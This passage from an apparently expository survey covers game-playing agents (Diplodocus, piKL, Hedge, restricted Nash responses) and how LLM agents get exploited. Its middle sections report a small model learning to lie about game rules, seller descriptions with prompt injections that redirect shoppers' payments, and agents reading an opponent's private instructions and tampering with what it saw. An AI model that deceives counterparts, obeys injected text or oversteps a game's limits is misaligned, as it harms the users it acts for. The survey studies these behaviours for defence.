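Here u(π) is the expected score of policy π given the other players' policies, and the sum runs over the available actions a. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from τ and is zero when they are identical. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent only maximises its score when λ is zero, and only imitates people when λ is very large.

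If Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, the best compromise is to play each action with probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). Suppose people support an ally 90% of the time and attack it 10% of the time, but attacking would raise the agent's expected score by 0.05. The agent still supports its ally about 85% of the time when λ = 0.1, but only about 6% of the time when λ = 0.01. If the anchor policy never plays an action, the agent never plays it either, however valuable it is.

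Jacob and colleagues tested Diplomacy agents that plan with a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from imitated human play. With λ = 0.1, an agent predicted people's orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than planning without the penalty and predicted people better. In a mixed pool of eight agents, the λ = 0.001 version had an average score of 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the same kind of search without the penalty and 13.4% for SearchBot.

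All eight agents in this pool had learned from human games, directly or through a network that imitates people. The result is evidence that piKL copes with different human-like styles of play, but it doesn't show how piKL would do among DORAs. Since the penalty applies to every player in the search, the agent also predicts that the others will stay fairly close to human play, which could make it more vulnerable to players who don't.

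### Diplodocus and Cicero

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined piKL with self-play to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. The anchor policy stays fixed during training. The agent assumes that each of the other players may have any of several values of λ. In most turns of a real game, these range from 0.1, for players who stay close to human habits, down to 0.0001, for players who mostly maximise their score. Diplodocus plays with λ = 0.0001, so it is close to a best response to a varied population of human-like players.

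The two versions, Low and High, were trained with different values of λ. High continued to predict people's orders well as self-play went on, whereas DORA moved further from human play. The researchers tested them in a pool of agents and in a tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one agent and six people, and four agents played 50 games each. BRBot in this table is a new agent trained to play a best response to an imitation of people.

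| Agent | Average score in the pool | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | 18% | 23% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than any person who played more than two games. But the tournament's standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly separate it from BRBot. The pool again consisted of human-like agents. Diplodocus is therefore an improvement when the other players are people or programs resembling them, but neither test shows that it could fit in with a group with other conventions.

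DORA's 13% among people is close to average, and far better than SearchBot's 1.1% among DORAs. People vary in skill and style, so they probably don't work together against an outsider as effectively as six copies of DORA do. DORA still did much worse than Diplodocus. Three expert players reviewed its games without knowing which agent was playing. One said it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it, and another thought it didn't allow for players wanting revenge.

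The tournament organisers told people that every game contained an AI agent, but not which player it was. One reason was that if the other six players knew, they would have an obvious common target among otherwise equal players and might agree to eliminate it first. A recognisable agent in a real setting would not have this protection. Others could act together against it simply because they could identify it, even if none could predict its moves or find a weakness in its play.

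Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, extended piKL-style planning to the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate in written messages. Meta tested it against people in an online league. A shared language helps an agent coordinate orders with people, but it would help less with programs that send misleading messages or don't negotiate in English.

### When the other player is a partner

DORA's poor cooperation with people has a parallel in a game with no competition. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for every soup, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

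Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why a wrong prediction can hurt more in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. In the zero-sum game, an agent prepares for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an agent relies on its partner to make the best move and expects 8 points, but both get 1 when the partner makes a mistake. An agent that has correctly prepared for the worst can't score less than it expects, whereas an agent that counts on a partner can. Diplomacy players also face this risk because they need allies, even though only one player can win.

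The researchers trained some agents through self-play and others with a model that imitated people. They then paired each agent with a second imitation model trained on different human games. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with this second model they struggled even to match an agent that only imitated people. Agents trained with a human model did much better. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

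Results were less encouraging for an agent that used a human model to plan. It did well when it had the exact policy of the simulated person, but it could do much worse when it had the other imitation model, because the two cooks got stuck. Both models came from the same collection of human games, so even a modest difference between the expected partner and the actual one could ruin a precise plan.

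Training with more varied partners does not always solve the problem. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent, trained with a method called FCP, that ignored its partner's evident preference for tomato soup and added onions to the partner's tomatoes, making the soup worthless.

Partners who follow distinct conventions may be more useful for training. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested this in one Overcooked kitchen with 25 people, who followed several different conventions. CoMeDi, an agent that had learned a range of conventions, scored higher with them on average than an expert human partner did. The three other agents did not. CoMeDi did better partly because it had found several human-like conventions and partly because it coped better when a partner departed from them.

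The same approach could prepare an agent for other programs, for example by training it among several independent runs of DORA as well as human-like agents. But the second DORA's 3.2% shows how easily one more run can produce a convention the agent wasn't trained on, and nobody knows how many runs would be enough.

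## Are today's language-model agents exposed to other AI agents?

Language models already shop and negotiate for people, and the other party may also be a program. Researchers have started to train agents to exploit these models, as earlier teams did against KataGo and DORA. Unlike KataGo and DORA, a language model also reads messages, so an adversary can mislead it with words as well as outplay it.

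### A small model learns to beat a larger one

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, ran this test in a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both announce at the same time how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to their claims. Both see the hands and claims before the next round.

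Two honest players can let the one with the winning hand take all ten coins. That player earns 100 and the other earns 0, and because each wins about half of the hands, each averages 50 a round. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages only 27.5.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that led to a high score. Its opponent was a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which has more than ten times as many parameters. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap in their rewards kept widening.

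One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS went along with this. In its written reasoning, GPT-OSS dealt with the arithmetic but didn't consider whether the other player might be lying.

A learner trained against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, also began to exploit its opponent after about 150 steps. That run took about 56 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $300 in access fees. An attacker can therefore train against a model without having a copy of it, at least at this scale. But the cost and OpenAI's rate limits kept Piche and colleagues to a single run, whereas they did three against GPT-OSS.

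These results show that a much weaker model can find an effective lie by trial and error. However, both victims were set to low reasoning effort and might have noticed that scissors don't beat rock if they had reasoned for longer, so the results don't show how the same models would do at their best.

Training can also produce an exploiter when nobody intends to build one. Piche and colleagues trained several families of open models against copies of themselves, rewarding each player only for its own score. All the models ended up playing greedily in every game. A company that trains a negotiating agent purely on the company's profits might end up with a similarly greedy agent.

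### Training an agent to retaliate

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that could cooperate without letting greedy opponents take advantage of them. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for smaller neural networks. A player's "advantage" in a round is how much better it does after the chosen actions than it would have expected to do from that position. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions that have a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment replaces this figure with

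credit(t) = A(t) + βγ B(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A(k), summed over all earlier rounds k.

A is the agent's own advantage and B is the opponent's. β sets the strength of the added term, and γ, which is below 1, gives older rounds less weight. If the agent has done well lately, the sum is positive and the added term strengthens actions that help the opponent, while a negative sum, which means the agent has done badly, strengthens actions that hurt the opponent.

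Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, and the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was −1 because the opponent took too much. The agent can now retaliate, but it loses 0.5 by doing so, and the opponent loses 1. The added term is 0.9 × (−1) × 0.9 × (−1) = 0.81, so retaliating gets a credit of −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31, and training makes it more likely. If the earlier round had gone well, with an advantage of +1, retaliating would get a credit of −1.31.

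The method needs the opponent's rewards only during training. In about half the training games, the agent also played against earlier versions of itself.

The researchers compared these agents with cooperators, which don't retaliate, and with greedy agents. The table also includes a version of the bargaining game with three kinds of item, publicly known values and no messages. When two different agents played each other, the first figure is for the agent named first.

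| Pairing | Average reward a round, no messages | Average reward a round, Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

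Against a greedy opponent in Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agents earned only 1.3 points less than a greedy agent would have, while the cooperators earned 10 less. The Advantage Alignment agents also took more than an equal share from the cooperators, so they weren't simply fair.

Piche and colleagues then repeated the original attack by training a new learner against fixed Advantage Alignment agents. The learner learned to cooperate, because the agents retaliated when it was greedy and this lowered its score. To defend themselves, the agents only had to respond to how their opponent treated them, without recognising what kind of opponent it was.

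The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and when the researchers tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model's output became malformed. The agents' resistance has also been shown only in experiments. A different kind of learner might find a way around retaliation, just as the attacker retrained by Tseng and colleagues got past KataGo's defence against ring attacks. Instructing a model without this training to play tit-for-tat worked in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but not reliably in the bargaining games.

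### Steering what an opponent learns

GPT-OSS couldn't learn from its losses because its parameters were fixed. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) showed that an opponent that does learn is vulnerable in another way, through opponent shaping. A player who does this chooses actions partly for their effect on what the other player will learn.

Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They played games with two possible moves per player, 20 rounds at a time. The ordinary learner saw only the moves from the previous round. After every 20 rounds, it adjusted its policy to raise its score, treating the other player as a fixed part of its environment.

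The shaper updated its policy only after five of these 20-round games, to maximize its total score across all five. It also received a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred. It could therefore learn, for example, that giving up points early would teach the opponent a habit that earned the shaper more points later.

One of the games was chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight pays best if the other driver swerves, but is disastrous if both do it. These are the average scores per round after training:

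| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent learned to keep cooperating with a shaper that nearly always defected, though it could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. In matching pennies, it lost almost every round, though it would have broken even on average by playing randomly. In both games, the opponent would have done better by following a simple, fixed equilibrium policy than by learning.

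The shaper did about as well against opponents that started with other habits. An ordinary learner given a summary of past moves did not exploit its opponent in the same way, so the shaper's extra information doesn't explain its success. Shaping can also benefit both players. In the stag hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after the stag, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and its opponent each averaged 3.96.

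These games were very simple, and the players could only name a move, not talk. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model, and don't know whether larger models are easier or harder to shape. The attack requires a victim that keeps training on its games with the attacker, so a language model whose parameters stay fixed after release is not exposed to it. But an exploiter can practise against a fixed model for as long as it stays in use.

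An agent may not be able to protect itself by updating its defences while an adversary is still learning. If it updates only to raise its recent score, it may learn exactly the behaviour that benefits the adversary.

### Dishonest sellers in a simulated market

A seller that meets thousands of shopping agents may not need to train anything. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial market, built mostly at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent gets a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. The researchers ran markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors, using invented data.

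They then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Three of the tactics were familiar from advertising to people: false credentials, invented reviews, and scare stories about competitors. The other two were prompt injections, passages written to look like instructions to the model. The stronger injection also claimed there was an emergency involving the other businesses.

| Customer's model | Advertising tricks | Prompt injection |
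|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version had some effect in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | False credentials and reviews raised payments | Often redirected all payments |

The GPT-4.1 row is uncertain. Bansal and colleagues describe the model as resilient, but Microsoft calls it significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash in a chart caption in its *Magentic Marketplace* announcement.

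Sellers could also gain an advantage without lying, by answering first. Every model that could complete purchases chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time, and the third offer's share was often close to zero. According to Bansal and colleagues, answering first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as answering later, more than any other competitive factor they measured. A business could exploit this with a fast program that has no other information about its customers.

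Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had this habit, although it resisted all the manipulative descriptions, so a model that resists deception can still be easy to exploit. The models also served their customers worse when a search returned 100 businesses instead of 3. The customers' total benefit fell by only 4.3% for GPT-4o, but by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

### Tactics that few people would fall for

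Most of the stronger models in the marketplace coped well with tricks that work on people. Some of the same researchers later looked for tricks that work on AI agents but not on people. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) suspect that the process of making language models safe has a human bias. The models learn from human writing, people judge what counts as a threat during training, and human testers try the attacks they can imagine. Attacks that would never fool a person may get little attention at each stage.

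To generate such attacks, the researchers gave a language model 2,500 Wikipedia articles on subjects from poker to Soviet history, and had it turn each into about 12 negotiation tactics. In one tactic, based on an article about neural networks, the buyer claimed that its payment software was mathematically unable to offer more than $3.

They tried the roughly 30,000 tactics in a sale of coffee beans. The seller had ten beans and valued them at $4 each, while the buyer valued them at $8 each, so both gained from any price in between. The seller could walk away, and the researchers counted a loss whenever it accepted less than $4 a bean. When GPT-5.1 played both sides without special tactics, all 1,000 negotiations ended at a price that benefited both. With GPT-5.1 as a buyer using the generated tactics, sellers made these losses:

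| Seller's model | Share of negotiations that ended in a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The rates for the two stronger models are low, but they are averages over all the tactics, most of which presumably failed. A real attacker would reuse the few that worked, so its success rate could be much higher. The count also leaves out cases where a tactic pushed the price down to just above $4, which would cost the seller most of its gain without counting as a loss.

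This experiment comes close to testing whether a program can exploit gaps in defences designed around people. But Huang and colleagues offer the human bias as a hypothesis and don't test it. They assume that a human seller would dismiss these tactics, and report no trials with human sellers. The AI sellers may simply have been too willing to go along with whatever any customer told them.

People can attack these agents too, and a person who thinks of a strange enough story can use it as well as a machine can. Huang and colleagues cite journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* who got an AI vending-machine operator to give away snacks and sell at a loss, partly by showing it forged documents.

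Most of these models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. Huang and colleagues report that related work found a similar pattern of vulnerability in newer models, including GPT-5.4. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests how well agents schedule meetings and buy products for a user, and covers GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models completed nearly all of their tasks, but often got the user a considerably worse deal than they could have.

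### Unfamiliar motives and moves

In the bargaining experiments, the adversary had a familiar aim, either a larger share of the coins or a lower price. A program could also have an aim that few people would have. For example, a group of AI agents taking a test might attack a company to find out how the test is scored.

A forecaster who knew only why people attack companies would probably consider money, secrets, politics or revenge, none of which would lead them to consider how a test is scored. The forecaster would also be wrong to treat the agents as independent attackers if they secretly worked together.

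Agents may also use moves outside the game as their opponent understands it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had language models play two-player text games on a simulated computer where they could find the opponent's private instructions. On average, the 12 models read those instructions in 17.5% of runs, and in 3.8% they tried to influence the opponent by changing what it saw. Reading rates ranged from zero for several models to 60% for one.

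An opponent that predicts only moves within the rules assigns no probability to either action, which makes this a practical case of the unawareness that Halpern and Rêgo describe. Roth and colleagues deliberately planted these opportunities, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such opportunities arise in ordinary use. Telling the models that they faced a very weak or very capable opponent made little difference, which suggests that the behaviour depended more on the model than on the opponent described to it.

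### Prediction and losses in the same agents

None of these experiments measured how well the victims predict people. GPT-OSS accepted a false statement as true, shopping agents followed planted instructions or took the first offer, and coffee sellers accepted absurd excuses. A better forecast of the opponent might have helped in some of these cases, for example by leading GPT-OSS to treat the opponent's statements as possible lies. But checking each claim against the rules would also have worked, without any opponent model.

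Binz and colleagues measured how well Centaur predicts people and artificial agents, but not whether it would lose to those agents. To connect the two findings, researchers could measure how accurately several agents predict human opponents, then train a separate exploiter against each agent and compare how much each agent loses. They would also need to match the agents for general ability, since more capable models may be both better at predicting people and harder to fool.

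*PieArena* (2026) provides part of such a comparison by having the same agents negotiate cases from business-school courses with people and with each other. Several agents matched or exceeded top business-school students. But an agent can negotiate well with people either by predicting them accurately or by setting a sensible limit and refusing to go beyond it, and only the first approach would depend on its model of people.

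Most other negotiation tests are less relevant to this question. According to *TERMS Bench*, they usually match one language model against another and score only the final result, such as how often they reach a deal or how they split the gains. A poor score could therefore mean either that the agent misjudged its opponent or that it predicted the opponent correctly and still chose badly.

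## Can an agent use its human model and still limit its losses to strangers?

Advantage Alignment made language models harder to exploit in experiments, but it puts no limit on what a new kind of opponent could win. In two-player zero-sum games, an agent can guarantee a limit on its losses without knowing anything about its opponent. Keeping that limit is harder when the agent also uses what it knows about people to win more.

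### A guarantee that needs no opponent model

The limit comes from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. For every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves,

max_π min_σ u(π, σ) = min_σ max_π u(π, σ) = v.

On the left, the agent commits to a policy π and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply σ. On the right, the opponent commits first. According to the theorem, committing first is no handicap if players announce probabilities instead of moves. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who has to announce a move will always lose, but one who announces a probability of one third for each move has an expected payoff of 0, whatever the opponent does.

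An agent with such a policy could publish its code. An adversary could practise against a copy for years and would still win no more than the game's value on average, as long as it couldn't predict the agent's random choices.

The game's value may be unfavourable to the agent. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, describe Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a bet per hand even when both sides play perfectly. They also point out that equilibrium policies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable. An agent in such a game can play its part in any equilibrium and keep the guarantee, so it doesn't face the problem of the two drivers on the narrow road.

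### Learning from results alone

Equal mixing wins nothing from people in rock-paper-scissors. An agent can do better without an opponent model by gradually shifting towards the moves that would have earned most so far. Hedge, an algorithm that Freund and Schapire introduced in 1997, does this as follows:

1. Give every move a weight of 1.
2. Play each move with a probability proportional to its weight.
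3. After the round, multiply each move's weight by exp(η × what the move earned or would have earned), where η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Regret is the difference between what the best single move would have earned over all the rounds, against the moves the opponent actually made, and what the agent earned. If there are N moves and T rounds, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, Hedge's expected regret is at most

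ln N/η + ηT/2.

The best choice of η makes the bound √(2T ln N). For N = 3 moves and T = 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.015 and the bound is about 148 points, or 0.015 points a round.

In rock-paper-scissors, the three moves' payoffs add up to 0 in every round, so at least one move, played every round, would have at least broken even. Hedge therefore loses at most 148 points on average over 10,000 rounds against any opponent. Against the adversary that played scissors 80% of the time, always playing rock would earn about 7,000 points, so Hedge earns at least about 6,850 on average. Unlike the Bayesian agent that faced this adversary earlier, Hedge learns to play rock without a list of possible opponents.

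People are harder to profit from because always playing paper earns only 0.1 points a round against them. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee Hedge any profit until about 220 rounds have passed. An agent can get that guarantee sooner by using its human model to set the starting weights. If it gives paper 90% of the weight and the other two moves 5% each, with the same η, its regret relative to paper is at most 81 points instead of 148. But its regret relative to rock or scissors can then be as high as 276 points, so the most it can expect to lose to a stranger rises to that amount too.

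Hedge would also have resisted the opponent shaping described in the previous section. In that prisoner's dilemma, a learner with low regret would have averaged close to 1 point a round or better, instead of 0.10, because it can't do much worse than always defecting.

But an agent with low regret can still suffer very large losses when the opponent reacts to what the agent has done. Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects forever. An agent that always defects earns 5 + 9,999 = 10,004 points in 10,000 rounds. It would have earned 30,000 by always cooperating.

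The agent has zero regret, because regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed. Against a sequence of one cooperation and 9,999 defections, always cooperating would have earned only 3 points. Hedge gradually shifts towards defection for the same reason.

No algorithm can guarantee good results by the more natural standard, which is what the agent would have earned if it had played differently and the opponent had reacted. One opponent might punish the agent forever for defecting in the first round, and another for cooperating. An agent that can't tell them apart will make the wrong first move against at least one of them.

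### Hedging the human model

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, asked what a program should do when it meets an opponent it can't model. They proposed ε-safe policies, which can lose at most ε relative to a safe value. The agent would choose the ε-safe policy that earns the most against its model of the opponent. This method was impractical for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors.

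Johanson and colleagues, whose unhedged poker programs did so badly against unfamiliar opponents, found a practical way to compute such policies, which they call restricted Nash responses. They change the game so that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays to win, without the agent knowing which it is facing. A restricted Nash response is the agent's strategy in an equilibrium of this modified game. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

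The rock-paper-scissors example is small enough to solve by hand. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the agent plays rock, paper and scissors. Against people who play 40% rock and 30% each of the other moves, it earns 0.1(b − c). It earns b − c against rock, c − a against paper and a − b against scissors, and an opponent who plays to win picks the lowest of these. The agent therefore maximises

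p × 0.1(b − c) + (1 − p) × min(b − c, c − a, a − b).

| p | Restricted response | Gain against people | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/6 | Equal mixing | 0 | 0 |
| Between 5/6 and 20/21 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.067 | 0.333 |
| Above 20/21 | Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

The middle policy keeps two thirds of the gain with one third of the exploitability. It plays paper instead of scissors, the worst move against people, and still plays enough rock to deter an opponent from playing scissors.

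Each threshold depends on how much exploitability a step adds for each point of gain. Moving from equal mixing to the middle policy adds 1/15 to the gain and 1/3 to the exploitability, or five points of exploitability per point of gain. This step is worthwhile only if the opponent is more than five times as likely to follow the model as to be an adversary, which means that p is above 5/6. Moving from the middle policy to always playing paper adds 20 points of exploitability for each further point of gain.

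Choosing at random between the two extreme policies works less well. If the agent always played paper in a third of the rounds and mixed equally in the rest, its exploitability would also be 1/3, but its gain would be only 0.033. It would still play scissors in two rounds out of nine, which loses points to people and adds little protection.

Always playing paper earned the same as equal mixing when adversaries accounted for 1 round in 11. The middle policy still earns 0.03 a round at that share, and it breaks even only when adversaries account for 1 round in 6.

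Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted response earns the most against the model of all policies that are no more exploitable. If another policy earned more without being more exploitable, it would also do better in the modified game, and the restricted response would not have been optimal there. A limit on exploitability follows just as directly. In the modified game, the agent could always secure the original game's value by playing an ordinary equilibrium policy, so its gain against the model has to pay for its possible loss to an adversary:

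exploitability ≤ gain × p/(1 − p).

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* states this limit and finds it very loose in practice. In Leduc poker at p = 0.5, exploitability could be as large as the gain under the limit, but it rarely reached a tenth of the gain. In rock-paper-scissors at p = 5/6, however, the middle policy's exploitability equals the limit.

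Johanson and colleagues then repeated their poker tournament with restricted responses. For each target, they chose p so that exploitability in the simplified game was close to 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The results below use the same unit.

| Program it learned to beat | Result against that program | Worst result against another | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | +85 | −23 | +43 |
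| PsOpti6 | +234 | −28 | +57 |
| A60 | +582 | −45 | +78 |
| A80 | +293 | −29 | +46 |
| S1239 | +111 | −20 | +59 |
| S1399 | +112 | −24 | +58 |
| S2298 | +31 | −11 | +54 |

All the worst results came against CFR5, the near-equilibrium program. The unhedged response to PsOpti4 would remain a better choice than CFR5 until about 27% of hands were against A80. The restricted response would remain better until about 60% were. Hedging reduced winnings most against the weakest targets, and the response to A60 gave up nearly three quarters of its winnings from A60.

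CFR5 itself averaged +56 against the same field. Three of the seven restricted responses did worse and three did only slightly better, so a hedged model of one program is of little use to an agent that usually meets others. Switching between several hedged models worked better. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four restricted responses and a regret-minimising method for choosing among them. The program didn't lose to any of the four opponents it had modelled, and it won more than CFR5 did from two competition programs it hadn't modelled.

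For an agent with a human model, p is the probability that its opponent plays as people do, and the agent may have little evidence for estimating it. If the agent assumes 90% and plays the middle policy, but the true figure is 70%, it loses about 0.05 a round. It would have lost 0.23 a round if it had always played paper.

### Trusting the model only where there are records

A single value of p treats every part of the model as equally reliable. Johanson and Bowling (2009) ran into this problem in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* when they built restricted responses to an overly aggressive poker program from records of its play. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable. Records of the program playing against itself were of no use, even with a million games. Where the records had gaps, the model assumed by default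 that the program would call, and the responses exploited that assumption even though it might be wrong.

Their data-biased response sets a separate probability for each decision the opponent might face. One version uses

p(I) = P_max × n/(s + n),

where n is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act in situation I. P_max is an overall cap, and s sets how quickly confidence grows. If n is 0, the agent drops the model for that situation and prepares for the most damaging play. Johanson and Bowling show that, with P_max = 1, this is the best policy for an agent that wants to do as well as possible under the least favourable of many prior beliefs, where s is the largest number of observations that any of those beliefs can count for.

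Most versions of the method no longer fitted the model too closely, even with the cap at 1. A version that trusted the model in any situation seen at least once still did, so removing the invented habits was not enough to prevent the problem. With only 100 or 1,000 recorded games, a version whose confidence rose steadily over the first ten observations won very little extra, but it became only slightly more exploitable as long as the cap was below 1. This version could also use the self-play records.

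The choice of s matters a great deal. Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors has seen ten moves: four rocks, three papers and three scissors. With s = 1 and no cap, its confidence is 10/11, so it plays rock a third of the time and paper the rest. Ten moves can't be split more evenly, so they are hardly evidence of a preference for rock. With s = 100, the agent would keep playing all three moves equally often until it had seen 500 moves in these proportions.

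An adversary often wins by steering the game into situations that people rarely reach, so human records contain little data on them. A data-biased response handles this well because it stops relying on the model in those situations. But n counts observations of the players in the records, so if the agent has seen people face a decision a million times, it will be very confident in its model there, even when its opponent is a program. Only P_max allows for that possibility, and choosing it is as hard as choosing p. In the rock-paper-scissors example, any cap below 5/6 would make the agent always mix equally.

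### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All these hedged policies can lose to some opponent. Safe exploitation has a stricter aim, which is to exploit an opponent's mistakes while still expecting at least the value of the game (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*). Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that this is possible in repeated games. The agent tracks how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and risks no more than that (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025, *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*).

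For example, rock-paper-scissors could have a fourth move, "pass", that only the opponent can use. Passing gives the agent 1 of the opponent's points. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability gains 1 point whenever the opponent passes and averages 0 against the other three moves. After one pass, the agent can risk that point by playing paper for certain in one round. If the opponent plays scissors, the agent loses the point and goes back to equal probabilities. If the opponent is a person with the usual tendency to favour rock, the agent makes a small profit and can continue.

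The account has to record average profit and leave out luck. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability will win a third of its rounds on average against anyone. If it treated each lucky win as points it could risk and played paper in the next round, an adversary who knew this would play scissors after every such win. The agent would average 0 in the first round and would lose a point in the second round a third of the time, so it would fall below the game's value.

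In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every move earns the same against equal mixing, so the opponent can't make a mistake. The account therefore stays at zero, and the agent never gets to use its human model. A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because any departure from equal mixing gives some opponent an advantage, and the agent has no earlier gains from the opponent's mistakes to offset it. The method is more useful in poker, where a player can lose money by folding an unbeatable hand. But according to Jeary and Turrini, it has worked only in small games whose equilibria researchers typically know in advance, and current ways of computing those equilibria don't scale to no-limit Texas Hold'em.

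### Checking the worst case before playing

Another approach tries to make the opponent model itself safe. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* uses a set of policies that contains the opponent's actual policy with high probability, so that the agent's expected payoff stays above the minimax value with high probability. This protection depends on the set containing the opponent's policy, and an unmodelled adversary's policy may be outside it.

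Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, separate the safety check from the model. They tested their method mainly in Leduc poker, in 800-hand matches. The agent starts with an approximate equilibrium policy and then works in four steps.

To detect deviations from equilibrium, the agent groups similar situations and counts the opponent's actions in each group. From each count, it computes a range that probably contains the action's true frequency. It flags the action only when the whole range is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The ranges allow for repeated checking, so under Li and Huang's statistical assumptions, the probability of ever raising a false alarm against an unchanging opponent is at most 5%.

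The agent builds a cautious model of its opponent by assuming the smallest deviation from equilibrium play that fits the data. For example, if an equilibrium player would raise 20% of the time and the estimated range for this opponent is 38% to 62%, the model assumes the opponent raises 38% of the time, an increase of 18 percentage points. Where the agent has flagged no deviation, the model is the equilibrium policy.

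The agent computes a restricted response to this model, applying the probability p separately at each decision. It can choose among seven values of p from 0 to 0.9, and can raise p by at most two steps at each of six checkpoints.

Before playing the new policy, the agent goes through the entire game to calculate how much the best possible opponent could win from it. If that amount exceeds a set limit, here 0.15 chips a hand, the agent discards the policy and stays at a lower p.

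The last step does not use the opponent model. If the model is wrong, the agent may miss a profit or make a small loss, but no opponent, even one who knows the agent's policy and adapts to it, can expect to win more than the budget plus a small numerical error. Li and Huang build their model from the current opponent's play, but the same check would work on a response to a model learned from human records.

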